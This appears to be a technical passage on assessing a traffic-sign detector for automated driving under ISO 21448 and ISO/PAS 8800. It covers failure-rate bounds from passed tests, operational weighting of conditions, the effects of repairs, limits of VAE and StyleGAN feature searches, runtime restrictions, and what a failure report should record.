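ISO 21448 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so even a correct overall failure rate does not measure risk alone. Missing a stop sign at an empty junction is less serious than missing one at a busy crossing. If low light mostly coincides with empty roads, its 46% share of failures (0.400/0.875) could overstate its share of the harm.

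### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Developers often want to report that a model passed every test. This result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, calculated the same way as for finding no side effects in 100 edited pairs. After 300 independent passes, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 tests only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). More generally, *n* tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

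ISO 21448 gives a similar example target, which is no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set number of hours. If hazardous events occur independently and at a constant rate, 300 hours without one gives an upper limit on their rate of about one per 100 hours.

The limit applies only to the distribution the team drew the tests from. Suppose low light makes up 1% of the generator's images and 5% of actual use. A 1% failure rate on generated images could mean that the detector misses every sign in low light and none elsewhere. In use it would then miss 5% of signs, so 300 passes on generated images rule out only operational failure rates above about 5%. This assumes that the detector does equally well on generated and real images of the same condition.

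Sampling from real driving avoids that problem but provides little evidence about rare conditions. Of 300 signs chosen at random, about 15 would be in low light. If the detector finds all 15, the upper limit on its low-light failure rate is 18%. At its true failure rate of 8%, the detector would find all 15 more than a quarter of the time. To show that the low-light failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 low-light signs.

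The tests must also be independent. Thirty edits to each of ten photographs make 300 images, but if the detector handles one version of a photograph well, it will probably handle the others too. Tests in a search for failures aren't independent either, because each image depends on the results of earlier ones. If a search that usually finds failures finds none, that is encouraging, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply.

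The team has to choose the model and the number of tests before testing starts. If it repairs the detector after each failure and reruns the same 300 images until they all pass, the result no longer gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate. The team needs 300 new images for the final test.

### Whether a repair lowers the overall rate

A repair can make the car less safe overall even if it reduces failures in the condition identified in the report. For example, retraining the detector on low-light images might cut its failure rate in low light from 8% to 4% but raise it in other conditions from 0.5% to 0.75%.

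| Mix of conditions | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Generator (20% low light) | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Actual use (5% low light) | 0.875% | 0.9125% |

The repair appears to remove almost a third of the failures on the generator's images, but in actual use the detector fails slightly more often than before. The team therefore needs results for every condition in the risk sum, weighted by the operational shares, to claim that a repair worked.

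A rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.75% is easy to miss. In 1,000 ordinary images, it means five failures before the repair and seven or eight after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team can get a more precise comparison by running both versions of the detector on the same images and counting those on which only one version fails.

### Whether the search has found every cause

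A feature report cannot show that the search for failures was complete. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find a failure whose cause their VAE did not learn to represent. They recovered a fault they had planted for images with bright backgrounds, but the VAE already encoded brightness. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, their VAEs produced only blurred images, and the researchers could not test a classifier.

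Lists of named features have gaps too. Hawkins's example requires data for every viable combination of its six features. Their levels make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or more than 74,000 if each must occur with all 43 types of sign in the original photographs, but the collection has about 52,000 images. Not every combination is viable, but many would probably still be missing. The simplified list also omits snow, so covering it completely would not show whether the detector works when snow is falling. Covering every interval of a VAE's latent dimensions has the same limit.

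ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises ISO 21448 as requiring the developer to show that the system is safe in known scenarios and unlikely enough to meet unknown unsafe ones. The standard does not require proof that a search was complete.

A team can measure something close to that likelihood by drawing 300 new cases at random from actual driving, running the detector on them, and diagnosing every failure. If none of the failures has an unlisted cause, the rate of such failures is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the diagnoses are correct, and a limit of 1% is far too high for many safety functions. But the result covers causes that the generator cannot produce, which further searching of its latent space would miss.

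### Monitoring a condition or excluding it from use

The main argument for feature reports is that the car's designers can act on them before anyone has repaired the model. If the designers know that the detector misses 8% of signs in low light, they can fit a light sensor and have the car slow down, hand over to the driver or refuse to start when it is too dark. They could not tell when a miss is likely from the overall miss rate of 0.875% alone.

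If the car never used the detector in low light, the failure rate in the remaining 95% of its use would be 0.5%. A real sensor will miss some dark conditions, but if it detects 90% of them, the rate is about 0.54%, which keeps most of the benefit. The safety case then has to cover the new risks, such as a driver who is slow to take over.

Hawkins's example includes both kinds of measure. A component before the detector can reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state. If the detector fails in thick fog, its developers can ask the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle to limit the requirement to lighter fog.

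A limit on a feature works only if the car can measure that feature. Le Coz and colleagues hope that expressing failure conditions as StyleGAN2 directions will help to control risks in safety-critical uses, but a car cannot measure a style channel. Someone has to convert the direction into a quantity such as light level in lux. Fog in Hawkins's example needs a similar conversion. The chosen model meets its target up to a haze setting of 0.5, and an engineer would need to know the equivalent visibility in metres before setting a limit.

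Naming the wrong feature as the cause of a failure could lead to the wrong restriction. Suppose nearly all of the generator's low-light images also show wet roads, and the detector fails because of reflections from the road. A car that stops using the detector in the dark would go without it on dry nights, when it works well, and keep using it on wet days, when it does not. The safety case would then rely on protection that the car lacks.

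Tran, Dolph and Zhao had this difficulty with faces in an older NASA study, *Enhancing Neural Network Explainability with Variational Autoencoders*. They hoped that VAE features might eventually help to certify software for small drones. But one latent dimension changed a person's smile together with skin tone and facial hair, and another changed the smile together with skin tone and face width. They concluded that the approach was not yet suitable for a critical system. Better generators have since reduced such mixing but have not eliminated it.

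The team can test the restriction directly by collecting real images that the light sensor would accept and measuring the failure rate on them. If the rate is still close to 0.875% when it should have fallen to about 0.54%, darkness was probably not the cause, or the sensor is not detecting it. Telling those two rates apart takes thousands of images, but the result does not depend on the generator or on anyone's interpretation of a latent direction.

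### What the report must record

An assessor should be able to repeat the tests and see how each claim follows from them. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case. For an edited image, this means recording who or what decided the correct answer. None of the standards discussed here prescribes a format for feature-level failure reports, so the following contents are a suggestion.

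| Record | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the tested model and its training data | A retrained model may fail for other reasons |
| Intended use and permitted failure rate | The same failure rate may be acceptable in one use and not in another |
| Version of the generator, its training data, and the conditions it cannot produce | Tests on its images cannot reveal failures in those conditions |
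| The tested model's accuracy on comparable real and generated images | A large gap suggests that flaws in the generator affect the results |
| The feature's name, how to measure it, and the range that causes failures | The car needs a measurable limit, such as a light level |
| Edit direction, edit strengths, and measured side effects | Another feature may have caused the failures |
| How the testers chose the latent codes, including random seeds, searches and discarded images | Failure rates from searches and random samples have different meanings |
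| Who or what labelled the images, and how often people agreed | An edit may have changed the correct answer |
| Number of tests and failures in each range, including ranges without failures | Percentages alone do not show how uncertain the results are |
| Results on independent real images | They show whether the failure occurs outside the generator |
| How common the condition is in use, with the source, region and season | The overall failure rate depends on it |
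| What the whole system does when the model fails | A wrong answer may or may not lead to harm |
| Failure rates in all conditions before and after any repair | A repair may have made other conditions worse |
| Features and combinations that nobody tested | They are part of the remaining risk |

The report should also state which of the four claims it supports. For example, if a team has confirmed ten failures on real low-light photographs but has no data on how often its cars drive in low light, it can report a triggering condition but not an overall failure rate.

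Some of these entries will go out of date when the team retrains the model or when the manufacturer starts selling cars in another country, which changes the share of driving in low light. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for collecting data from vehicles in use and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. If the cars record light levels, the team can replace the assumed 5% with a measured share and recalculate the overall rate.
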